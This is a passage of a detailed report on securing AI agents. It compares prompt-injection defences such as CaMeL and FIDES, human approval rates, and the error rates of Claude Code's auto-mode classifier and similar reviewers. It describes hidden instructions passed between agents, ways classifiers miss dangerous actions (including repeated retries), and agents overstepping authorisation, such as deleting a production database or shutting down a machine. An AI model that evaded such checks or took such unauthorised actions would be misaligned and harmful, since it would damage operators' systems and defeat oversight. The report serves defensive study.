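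A stranger's email can therefore cause a false calendar event, but too little information gets through to give the main model new instructions. The same method works for choosing from a short list of tasks, though it can still allow serious harm if one of the tasks is dangerous. Choosing between scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply and forwarding an email takes less than two bits, but forwarding the wrong email could expose a secret.

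### Simpler designs for narrower agents

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that general-purpose agents built on current kinds of language model can offer reliable guarantees. They describe six patterns for agents with narrower jobs. In each pattern, once the agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a consequential action.

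| Pattern | How it limits untrusted text | What an attacker may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from fixed actions and never sees their results | Influence the choice through the user's request |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading anything | Change the contents of a planned email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each file and returns, for example, only yes or no | Get the attacker's own file wrongly included |
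| Dual LLM | The model with tools handles untrusted text only by reference | Change a value, such as an address |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Change the values that the program passes on |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Influence the step that comes before the deletion |

Suppose an agent collects invoices from a set of files and sends them to the accounts department. With an ordinary agent, a malicious file could contain an instruction to email other files to an attacker. Under the map-reduce pattern, the model that reads the file can output only whether it is an invoice, so the worst outcome is that the malicious file itself goes to the accounts department. The attacker could also achieve that by submitting a fake invoice.

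The patterns suit different threats. Context minimisation is for users who may be hostile, such as a customer who tells a car dealer's chatbot to offer a huge discount. The chatbot turns the request into a database search, and the customer's words are removed from its context before it writes a quote. Planning in advance doesn't help here, because the plan is based on the request that contains the malicious text.

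### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, the collection of tasks and hidden instructions that Yu and colleagues also used for NOMOS. The agent used GPT-4o, now an old model. The table gives the share of tasks the agent completed in runs without attacks, and the number of attacks that succeeded in separate runs. Costa and colleagues had reviewed the attacks by hand and removed those the benchmark had misjudged.

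| Design | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES without label checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

FIDES needs the label checks for complete protection, since 21 attacks got through without them. Its variables help the agent complete more tasks under those checks. The ordinary agent completed an average of 84% of tasks across the four kinds without protection and 42% with label checks, while FIDES with the same checks completed 50%. With o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, FIDES's lead under the checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

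The zeros partly reflect how Costa and colleagues assigned the labels. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in AgentDojo used it, so the labels covered every route used in the test. An operator has to assign labels without knowing where attacks will come from.

Later studies have tested CaMeL with other models and attacks. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, built a test in which a model rewrites each hidden instruction after seeing whether earlier versions worked. Against GPT-4o mini, this raised the success rate against PIGuard, a filter that looks for malicious text, from 0% to 28%. Rewording an instruction does not change its origin, so it gives little help against a system that tracks where data came from. CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defences overall, but on four of the five models it also reduced the share of completed tasks more than any other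 defence. (Ma also wrote ROPE, another of the ten.)

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on newer models in October 2026, using a version of AgentDojo that divides each job among several agents. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. Most of the improvement came from the older models. CaMeL reduced the attack success rate on GPT-4.1 from 36.1% to 0.5%, whereas the rate without CaMeL was already 1.5% on Claude Fable 5 and zero on GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5 might still fail against stronger attacks that adapt to it.

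On a second benchmark, in which agents help maintain industrial equipment, CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. An operator using one of those two models would get noticeably fewer tasks done in order to prevent attacks that already rarely succeed, which makes sense only where a successful attack could do great damage.

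These tests ran CaMeL without any policies, so they measured only the protection that comes from fixing the plan, not how well the labels prevent theft or how many legitimate actions a policy would block. One of the study's authors also helped create CaMeL.

### When one agent instructs another

Labels protect a system only if they stay attached to the data. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send Julie a Slack message summarizing job applicants. One agent read a database, another sent messages, and a coordinator instructed both. The database contained a hidden request to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

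The database agent and the coordinator correctly handled the text as untrusted data. The coordinator then inserted the summary into its written instruction to the messaging agent. That agent treats the coordinator as its user, so its privileged model read the hidden request as part of a trusted instruction and added the email to its plan. Every attack that still succeeded in the tests of individually protected agents worked this way.

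The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each agent separate channels for instructions and data. The coordinator can write "send the attached summary to Julie" and pass the summary as a variable that the messaging agent's privileged model cannot read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. No attacks succeeded against this version in 949 trials per model, so the true success rate for each model could still be as high as about 0.4%. On the maintenance benchmark, its average task completion rate was 3.2 percentage points lower than ordinary CaMeL's.

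### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

If a user asks an agent to do everything on an online to-do list, the agent cannot plan until it has read the list, and whoever wrote the list chooses the actions. Such requests are also the most vulnerable to attack. When Ma and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini without any defence, hidden instructions succeeded in 87.5% of cases where the user left the choice of action to outside content, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% in the two groups of more specific tasks.

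A system that bases its plan on the request alone can prevent most of these attacks, but often by refusing the task. How much this matters depends on the work. Costa and colleagues found that in only 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks, but about 43% of its banking and Slack tasks, the right sequence of actions depended on what the agent read. In many of the banking tasks, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is also what an attacker using prompt injection wants the agent to do.

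The user can sometimes solve this by being more specific. If the instruction is "Pay the electricity bill in this file, up to $200", only the account and the exact amount come from the file. A rule about known recipients, like the one in NOMOS, can then check the account.

### Labels that spread

Combining data can only make a label more restrictive. If an agent summarises ten files that different groups may read, the user may be the only one allowed to read the summary, even if it contains nothing secret. Untrusted labels spread the same way. In the FIDES tests, the ordinary agent with label checks could no longer make most payments once it had read one untrusted item, which is why it completed so few banking tasks.

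Keeping untrusted data in variables delays this, and so does labelling each field of an email separately instead of the whole message. Other researchers try to identify which earlier messages influenced a model's answer and drop the labels of the rest. Costa and colleagues mention a method that regenerates the answer from only the influential messages, so the discarded ones cannot affect it.

An operator could also relabel a document as trusted if a classifier finds no attack in it. This allows more work to proceed but makes the label check a probabilistic defence, because the classifier can miss attacks.

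Labels also miss information that leaks through the agent's choice of actions. If an agent visits a public website only when a confidential file mentions a merger, the visit reveals that the file mentions one. Schneider's monitors could not detect such leaks exactly either. To block them, FIDES would have to forbid almost all public actions after the agent has read anything confidential, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

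### Exceptions and false content

Someone has to decide which sources to trust, who may read each file and which actions count as consequential. Some labels are easy to derive. For example, an email's sender and recipients are presumably allowed to read it, though that label is too strict if the user has also forwarded the email to others. Willison worries about any system that makes ordinary users think about security policies, which he says he still finds difficult after two decades of work in the field.

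When the labels don't allow an action, the user may have to decide whether to permit it. CaMeL can't distinguish Bob's new address from a thief's, so the user must check it. If the user approves it without looking, as Claude Code's early users did with permission prompts, the labels give no protection.

Some attacks need no exception to the rules because they change only the content of a permitted action. If a user asks an agent to email the day's schedule to their boss, a malicious calendar entry cannot redirect the email under any of the planning designs, but it can fill the email with false appointments. In the FIDES tests, three attacks succeeded by AgentDojo's criteria even with the label checks on, but Costa and colleagues excluded them because they broke no rule. Their categories for such cases include altered text and Slack messages that the policy allowed.

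A stricter policy could require the content of a message to be trusted as well as its recipient. This would prevent the agent from sending the user's manager a summary of a stranger's email, even though the manager may want to know what the stranger wrote. Labelling the summary with its source may be more useful than refusing to send it, because the manager can then judge how far to believe it.

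## Human approval and model-based checks

When written rules don't determine whether an action should run, operators can leave the decision to a person or a second AI model. Both make mistakes, and several recent tests have measured how many.

### When the command is not enough

Microsoft argues for judgement using everyday cloud operations, such as restarting a machine, adding capacity or shutting down a virtual machine. Restarting a disposable test machine does little harm, but restarting one that other production systems depend on could cause an outage. A restart also makes sense if the machine has clearly stopped responding, but not if the agent has imagined a failed check. The command may be the same in all these cases, so a rule that examines only the command has to allow all restarts or refuse them all.

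Shell commands can be just as ambiguous. Wu, Chen and colleagues show in *Shall We Approve?* (2026) that `make clean && make` may delete only old build files in one project but delete the source code and its history in another. Jing, Chen and colleagues note in *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) that permission can change while the action stays the same. For example, an agent may be allowed to issue a refund while its delegation is active, but not after someone revokes it.

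These examples are evidence against rules that consider only the command. A policy engine can also look up whether a machine is in production and whether its health check failed in the last five minutes. A rule requiring all five safety checks would have prevented the mistaken shutdown by Microsoft's agent. Judgement is harder to replace with rules when nobody foresaw the relevant fact or when code cannot extract it. For example, if an engineer has written in a support ticket that a machine holds the only copy of some customer data, a person or a model has to read the ticket and understand that the machine should stay on.

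### What an approval rate shows

Claude Code originally left such decisions to its users, who approved about 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Anthropic attributes the high rate partly to approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request as the number grows.

A high approval rate does not by itself prove carelessness, because most requests are probably harmless. If b is the share of requests that are dangerous, c the share of dangerous requests that the user refuses, and f the share of harmless requests that the user refuses, then

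approval rate = 1 − b × c − (1 − b) × f

If 1% of requests are dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of requests, only one percentage point fewer than a reviewer who approves everything without looking. If 3% are dangerous, a reviewer who refuses exactly those has the same 97% approval rate as one who refuses 3% of requests at random.

Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them, which suggests that they read plans more closely. But people may reject a plan because they want a different design, so the comparison is weak evidence of their attention to danger.

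A test of reviewers' attention should mix a few requests known to be dangerous among many ordinary ones, then measure how many dangerous requests the reviewers catch and how many harmless ones they refuse. It should also compare their performance on early and late requests, since fatigue takes time to develop. Ideally, the reviewers would be working on their own projects, where they have something to lose.

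Anthropic ran a test that meets some of these conditions. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The research company replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands overall, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated reviewer, blocked 89% of the same commands.

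The decline within sessions is better evidence of fatigue than the 97% approval rate. However, the testers may have been less careful because they were not working on their own code, and more careful because they knew that someone was evaluating them. Anthropic sells the product that won the comparison, and it does not report how many harmless prompts the testers refused.

Adding these reviewers to auto mode would have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the reviewers caught 6 of those.

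### Watching the agent instead of approving each step

Many users no longer approve every step. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks.

Anthropic found that as users gain experience, they use full automatic approval more but also interrupt the agent more often. Full automatic approval rises from about 20% of sessions to over 40%, and interruptions rise from about 5% of turns to 9%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

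These users may supervise more efficiently by saving their attention for when the agent goes wrong, but the figures don't show whether they prevent more harm. Someone watching an agent's progress can stop it from gradually drifting off task, but would have had little chance of stopping the request that deleted PocketOS's database within nine seconds. Anthropic also warns that drift becomes harder to notice as agents write more complicated commands and people run several agents at once.

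### How auto mode reviews an action

Auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier. Anthropic made it the default for several subscription plans in August 2026. By 12 November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three routes for a tool call:

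1. Calls that only read or search run immediately, as do calls that the user's own narrow rules permit. Auto mode suspends broad rules, such as one that allows any Python program, because they would let dangerous commands skip the classifier.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run immediately, because developers can review them with version control, which records changes to a project.
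3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands and web requests.

The classifier first gives a one-word verdict, following instructions to block if in doubt. If it flags the action, it examines the same material again, reasoning step by step, and the second verdict is final. It compares the action with more than 20 rules about what to block, then with a list of exceptions, and then with what the user asked for. For example, "clean up my branches" does not authorise the agent to delete a batch of them.

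The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. The agent's explanations therefore cannot influence the classifier's decision, and an injected instruction on a web page does not reach it directly. A separate check scans tool results for injected instructions and warns the agent about them.

The agent receives the reason for each refusal and can try something safer. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision returns to the user. If no user is present, the session ends instead.

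Anthropic has since added "hard denies", a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, such as sending secrets to an outside address. These are weaker than an egress control because they still depend on a model classifying the action correctly.

### Auto mode's error rates

Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees, 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, and 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised.

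| | Harmless calls blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First verdict only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both verdicts | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second verdict removes most of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% figure comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected those cases from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the set leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed.

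In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of each change outweighed its benefits.

Newer tests used different actions, so they do not show whether the 17% has fallen. Anthropic had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, insert artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.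 Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap.

In a separate test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode. Auto mode explains little of this result, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded on average without it. Willison responded that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem but wanted more independent confirmation.

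One independent test found a much higher miss rate. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as cancelling "the stale jobs" on a computing cluster where some jobs belonged to other people. The agent attempted 142 unsafe actions, and auto mode allowed 115 (81%).

Many of these actions never reached the classifier. When the agent could not find the usual command for deleting stored data, it edited a file in the project folder that listed the data, and auto mode does not check such edits. Real systems rarely keep their records in the project folder, so this gap probably matters less in practice. But even among the actions it checked, the classifier allowed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. Ji and colleagues stress that their rates are not comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they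 designed the requests to be hard to judge. They also tested an early version of the classifier, which Anthropic later strengthened.

### How many bad actions get through

Suppose an agent attempts 10,000 actions and 100 of them (1%) are dangerous. At Anthropic's original rates, auto mode blocks 83 of the dangerous actions and lets 17 through. It also blocks about 40 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so roughly a third of its refusals are false alarms. If only 10 of the actions (0.1%) are dangerous, auto mode lets fewer than two of those through, but more than four in five of its refusals are false alarms.

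The table applies each measured miss rate to the same 100 dangerous actions.

| Reviewer | Kind of dangerous action | Number that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Paid testers | Planted commands | 86 |
| Auto mode | The same planted commands | 11 |
| Auto mode | Apollo's attacks, after strengthening | 7 |
| Auto mode | Real overeager actions | 17 |
| Auto mode | Actions on ambiguous requests | 81 |

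The same reviewer can miss 7% of one kind of action and 81% of another, so an operator cannot assume a published miss rate applies to their own agent's work. The damage from missed actions still depends on the limits around the agent.

The classifier offers less protection when an agent can retry. If the classifier misses 17% of dangerous attempts and its misses are independent, an agent that makes three attempts has about a 43% chance of getting at least one through. As with repeated prompt injections, the actual figure would probably be lower because failures cluster.

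### Showing the reviewer what a command does

Wu and colleagues built Caper, which, like the policy engine Tether, runs a command before deciding whether to keep its effects. Tether applies fixed rules to those effects, whereas Caper has a model compare a short report of them with the user's request. Caper runs the command in the agent's own container, disconnected from the network. If the model rejects the command, Caper restores the container to its earlier state and tells the agent why.

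Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task had a counterpart with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

| Reviewer | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | – |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| A model that reads the conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
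| The same model, with predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same model, with observed effects (Caper) | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The model prevented most of the harm without seeing any effects, but it also blocked most of the harmless twins. Seeing the effects let it tell the harmful cases from the harmless ones. Caper took about three seconds per decision, roughly as long as the same model without the report.

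Wu and colleagues designed these tasks to hide the harm from anyone who reads only the command, so the tasks favour Caper. They also ran auto mode with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier and a Chinese model, GLM-5.3-Flash, as the agent, so the results may differ from those of Anthropic's setup. On SABER, a broader benchmark by other researchers, 19.7% of tasks ended in harm without a reviewer, 14.8% with auto mode and 6.7% with Caper.

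Caper can undo only what happens inside the container. It cannot restart a real production server on a trial basis, so it doesn't help with Microsoft's examples. A malicious program could also detect the trial and behave well until it is over, and Wu and colleagues did not test Caper against attackers who do this.

### Scoring the operation, the target and the evidence

For actions on live systems, Microsoft plans a separate guard outside the agent's reasoning loop. Before Azure SRE Agent acts, the guard will score three things:

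- **Operation:** what the action does. For example, a restart is usually less serious than shutting a machine down and releasing its resources.
- **Target:** what the action affects, such as a test machine or a critical production system.
- **Evidence:** whether the reasons for the action are current and supported by more than one source.

Low-risk actions with current evidence run without approval. Actions on critical targets, or with too little evidence, wait for a person's approval. In the mistaken shutdown, two of the five checks were missing, so the guard should have stopped the agent even though it had permission to act.

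Microsoft is still building this guard and calls it the least settled part of its design. Ordinary code could do some of the scoring, because it can look up whether a machine is in production and how old a log entry is. Deciding whether the log entries show that the machine has failed may require a model, which could make the same mistake as the agent.

Microsoft says that until the guard is ready, its agent in production may read freely, needs a person's approval for every change, and may not delete anything. The product's documentation is less strict. Microsoft's *Run modes* says customers can choose an autonomous mode, in which the agent makes changes without asking, and that this is the default for incident response plans and scheduled tasks. Even in the stricter review mode, only changes to Azure infrastructure need approval, so the agent can send emails without it. The production rule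 may therefore describe how Microsoft runs its own agents, or a different version of the product.

The documentation advises customers to start in review mode for two to four weeks, then switch to autonomous mode for the kinds of task they consistently approve. This is sensible if they have been reading the requests, but approvals given out of habit are not evidence that the agent can be trusted with those tasks.

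### Dividing the work

A system can combine rules with judgement if judgement cannot override the most important rules. NVIDIA arranges its controls for coding agents in four levels. At the top level, the company using the agent lists sensitive files outside the project folder that the agent may never touch, even with the user's approval. The second level lets the agent work freely inside the project folder, except on configuration files. The third allows specific exceptions, such as reading one particular access key, and the fourth requires a person's approval for anything else.

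The decision about a single action then follows this rule:

run = not forbidden **and** (allowed in advance **or** approved by a reviewer)

Suppose an operator forbids an agent from deleting production data but allows it to restart test servers. A reviewer decides whether it may restart a production server. If the reviewer is wrong, the company may suffer an outage, but the data remains safe. The operator has to enforce the ban with something the reviewer does not control, such as a credential without delete permission.

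Jing and colleagues provide evidence for using rules wherever a permission can be written as one. They gave models 1,215 requests that ordinary policy engines, including Cedar, had already decided correctly. Even the best model, Qwen3.5-27B, agreed with the engines only 99.1% of the time, wrongly approving one request and wrongly refusing ten.

Adding reviewers also has drawbacks. When Jing and colleagues had a second model check everything the first had approved, the second model caught the one wrong approval but also blocked 171 legitimate requests, more than a fifth of the total. In another test, a small model had to justify its decisions in a set format and gave unreadable output for about three quarters of them. The system blocked all of those actions by default, so counting blocked actions alone would have made the model look like a strict and effective reviewer.

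People can then focus on the few decisions with the highest stakes. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This review may be unreliable, because testers in Anthropic's own study caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands, even early in a session. An engineer who sees one request a day, about a system they know and with a summary of its effects, would probably do better, but the study did not test that.

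### Where they still disagree

Anthropic, Microsoft and NVIDIA all combine fixed limits with judgement, but they differ in what they leave to judgement. Anthropic lets a model approve most everyday coding actions because it compares the model with the inattentive user who would otherwise approve them. It acknowledges that this is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. NVIDIA leaves exceptions to people. Microsoft prefers deterministic enforcement to a model's judgement wherever it has the choice. It expects better models to let more actions run without review, but not to reduce the damage when an action goes wrong.

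Designs also differ on what a reviewer should read. Anthropic withholds tool results from its classifier because attackers can put text in them. It also found that the classifier was worse at catching overeager actions when it was given both tool results and the agent's own messages. Microsoft's guard has to consider the evidence behind an action, much of which comes from tool results. Caper's model reads shortened tool results and is told not to follow any instructions in them, which is a probabilistic defence.

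One compromise is to have ordinary code collect the facts. Anthropic's classifier now receives the state of a code repository before a command that could discard unsaved work, and receives information on whether an upload's destination is public or private. An attacker has less influence over these facts than over a web page or a log message. But code can collect only the facts a designer thought to include, so the classifier would still not receive the engineer's note in the support ticket.

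## When the controls are needed and when they are not

Every control takes money or time, or prevents some useful work, so an operator has to decide where a good agent can do without one. A good track record shows that the agent has seldom failed at its past work. It is weaker evidence about failures that begin with someone else, such as a deceived user, and it gives little assurance to people who cannot see it.

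### Irreversible and very costly actions

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, describes an agent that installs security patches on a company's computers. A malicious employee asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent can write to any file, so it does both, and the company loses records that might have revealed an intrusion.

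The smallest sufficient control is a log store that lets the agent add entries but not delete them. This doesn't interfere with patching. A more trustworthy agent might refuse a request to delete logs, but it would have to guess the sender's motive, because an honest administrator could make the same request to free disk space.

The earlier break-even calculation implies that few operators could run enough trials to show that a cheap check on a very costly action is unnecessary.

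Irreversibility alone doesn't justify a check. Nobody can unsend a routine order confirmation, but a mistaken one does little harm.

### Private data, shared agents and new code

An agent with all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta can be tricked into sending private data to an attacker, unless the operator removes one of them. This control is still needed when a model has a better record of resisting attacks, because attackers can keep trying new wording and, as the NCSC argues, it may never be possible to rule out prompt injection completely. The case for the control is weaker when the data has little value. If an assistant can read only a shopping list, its user could reasonably accept the low rate at which attacks succeed against the best current models.

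An agent shared by people with different access rights can become a confused deputy. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings. An employee could ask it about next week and learn that the board is meeting to discuss redundancies. To prevent this, the operator can run each search with the permissions of the person asking. Even an agent with perfect judgement would need a reliable way to know who is asking, and a typed message doesn't provide one. The agencies also warn against checking permissions only when the system starts, because an employee may lose access later.

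Running newly written code beside valuable secrets is dangerous even if the operator trusts the agent and it writes good code. The program may install a library with hidden malware, which can then steal any access keys it finds. Human developers face the same danger because they also install packages from untrusted sources, several times a week according to Anthropic. The operator can keep the keys out of that environment or supply them through a credential proxy.

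### Long runs and many copies

Small failure rates add up over a long unattended run, and the agent may repeat a failure before anyone notices the first one. Anthropic also warns that an agent can save an injected instruction in its memory and reload it every time it starts.

The smallest sufficient control is a cap on total spending, deletions or messages across all copies of the agent, and a tested way to stop every copy. Participants in a workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) pointed out that isolating one machine may not stop an agent with access to many services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. The operator must therefore also be able to revoke the agents' credentials.

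A long, good record can justify raising the cap, but not removing it where the copies' combined loss would be serious, because every copy may fail on the same unfamiliar input. If the copies only rewrite drafts, a limit on computing costs may be enough.

### Tests without safeguards, and harm to outsiders

When a laboratory tests an agent with its safeguards switched off, the finished product's track record no longer applies. The agent may attack real systems, as happened in July 2026. The smallest control that suffices is a test network with no route to real systems. The laboratory cannot rely on trusting the agent, because the test is often meant to find out what the agent will do without its safeguards.

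In October 2026, NIST, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten practices for training and testing highly capable agents. The agencies recommend using single-use infrastructure where possible, limiting network access to a strict list of approved destinations, and routing any necessary access through a monitored gateway, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. They also say laboratories should assume that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", as quoted in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

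Agents can also harm people who never chose to rely on them, such as a patient whose records a hospital's agent handles. These people usually cannot inspect the agent, and the operator may underestimate their losses. Suppose a mistake would cost the operator $10,000 and outsiders $90,000. If the operator counts only its own loss, it will value a limit that prevents the mistake at a tenth of its total worth.

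In such cases, the operator needs a limit that an independent auditor can check and a record of who authorised each action. NIST argues that agents should have their own identifiers and credentials, tied to the identity of the person or system operating them. It considers this especially important in finance and health care, where nobody should be able to deny a transaction they authorised. The operator's confidence in its agent cannot replace the limit and the record, because a patient cannot check whether that confidence is justified.

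Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the October practices leave victims dangerously exposed. The practices do include channels for receiving reports and call for sharing details with the public as early as feasible, but laboratories can choose whether to follow them.

### When extra limits add little

If an agent works in a temporary container that holds a copy of public code, with no access keys and no network connection, the worst it can do is waste computing time and ruin the container, which the operator can replace in seconds. Asking a person to approve each command would protect almost nothing. Anthropic recommends a similar arrangement for trying out unvetted tools, using fake data first. But the environment has to be disposable. PocketOS's agent was working in a staging environment when it deleted the production database.

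An agent that only reads public data may need very little containment. If a bus company's agent can only look up published timetables, its worst mistake is to give someone the wrong departure time. A sandbox would not prevent that, but testing and better data might.

Octopus Deploy, which sells software for releasing applications, goes further and argues that "sandbox" has little meaning for shared agents built for one job, because they act only through tools that companies can secure with their existing access policies. This is a good argument against putting every such agent in a virtual machine. It doesn't justify relying on trust, because access policies are also limits from outside the agent. Octopus Deploy supports sandboxes for agents on personal computers, where they can run almost any command.

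If mistakes are easy to reverse, correcting them may take less time than preventing them. Suppose an agent makes 200 edits a day to documents with a full version history, and 2% of the edits are wrong. If each mistake takes 5 minutes to find and undo, staff spend 20 minutes a day on corrections. Approving every edit at 20 seconds each would take 67 minutes, and the reviewer would probably still miss some mistakes. This reasoning applies only until someone relies on the document. For example, customers may act on a wrong price in a published catalogue before anyone corrects it.

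In an emergency, refusing to act can do more harm than acting wrongly. Let W be the cost of waiting for a person, M the extra damage from a wrong action, and p the probability that the agent is wrong. Assume that the right action ends the emergency at once, while a wrong one does its own damage and still leaves the operator waiting for a person. Letting the agent act is then better on average if

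p × (W + M) < W, or p < W / (W + M)

Suppose an online shop is down and losing $2,000 a minute, and the nearest engineer is 15 minutes away. Waiting would cost $30,000. If a mistaken restart would add $10,000 of damage, the agent should restart the server unless it is wrong more than 75% of the time. If a mistake could instead corrupt the payment records and cost $5 million, the acceptable error rate falls to about 0.6%, and waiting is usually safer.

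The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise operators to make agents stop and ask a person in uncertain situations. That default works well when waiting does little harm, but in this outage waiting would cost the shop $30,000. The shop could authorise one restart in advance and continue to block riskier actions. It should also have ordinary code confirm that the server is down, because an attacker could invent an emergency in a message to the agent.

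### Testing whether a limit is legitimate

A restriction can be useful when someone introduces it and pointless a year later. An operator can judge whether one is legitimate by asking four questions:

1. **What harm does it prevent?** The operator should be able to name an event, such as a payment to a fraudster.
2. **Is it proportionate to the agent's access?** The work it prevents should be small compared with the damage the agent could do. Anthropic treats too much friction for expert users as a failure, just like too much trust in inexperienced ones.
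3. **Would it apply to a trusted person with the same access?** If not, the operator should be able to point to a relevant difference between the person and the agent.
4. **Does someone review it when the access changes?** Microsoft found that an MCP server could expand what it offered after approval, and that the protocol had no way to detect the change. The review therefore has to cover what the tools can do now as well as the permissions on record.

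The comparison with a person has limits. An agent can act much faster and run in many copies, so it may need a rate cap that no employee has. Some companies also impose pointless rules on their staff, and applying those rules to an agent would not justify them.

The invoice agent in Karliner's commentary for SC Media may propose corrections but needs separate authorisation to change a supplier's bank details. This restriction prevents a specific harm, because a fraudster who changed those details could receive the supplier's payments. It still leaves the agent free to do almost all of its work. A careful company would also require a second person to confirm such a change even when a trusted clerk makes it. If the company later limits the agent to reading invoices, it can drop the approval step, because the agent will no longer be able to change anything. The restriction passes all four tests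 as long as the company reviews whether it is still needed.

Suppose a company requires approval for every web request by a research agent that reads public websites from a temporary container. The company introduced the rule to prevent data theft when the agent also handled customer files, and nobody reviewed it after the company removed those files. The rule is now excessive because the agent has no private data, no accounts and no access to internal systems. It may interrupt the work hundreds of times a day, and the company would never ask a human researcher to get permission before opening each web page. If someone gives the agent customer files again, the company will need to limit the agent's outgoing connections, though a short list of approved destinations would probably work better than constant approvals.

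The six-agency guidance lists outgoing network connections among the actions that may need human approval where an error would have serious consequences. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also ask organisations to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. A company that did so would exempt the research agent from approval, so the guidance does not support the excessive rule.

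### What trust can change

A good record can justify giving an agent more access or reviewing less of its work. Suppose a shop lets its agent issue refunds of up to $100, with a daily total of $5,000. Staff check 600 refunds and find no mistakes, so they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.5% are wrong. The shop then raises the limit per refund to $500. At a 0.5% error rate, the maximum expected loss per refund rises from 50 cents to $2.50, but the agent still cannot pay out more than $5,000 a day.

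The shop might also check one refund in ten instead of all of them. It should still look closely at the first large refunds, because they may attract fraudsters who had ignored the small ones.

Karliner recommends giving an agent more autonomy only after realistic attacks show that it stays within its permissions and that the operator can detect and stop attempted violations. Much of this evidence is about the controls rather than the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners similarly recommend increasing autonomy in stages and reducing it after failures. If the operator replaces the model, the new one should start with less access, because the existing record describes the old model's behavior.

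Better protection against the damage a model could do can also justify wider use. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview because it judged the possible damage too great. It expected wider release of similarly capable models to become appropriate as defenders strengthened critical systems and safeguards improved.

An agent should not be able to change its own permissions, delete its own logs or decide when it needs approval, however much trust it has earned. If an agent could raise its own refund limit, the limit would be only as reliable as the agent. The six agencies leave it to the system's designers and operators to decide when to require approval.

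### What official bodies recommend

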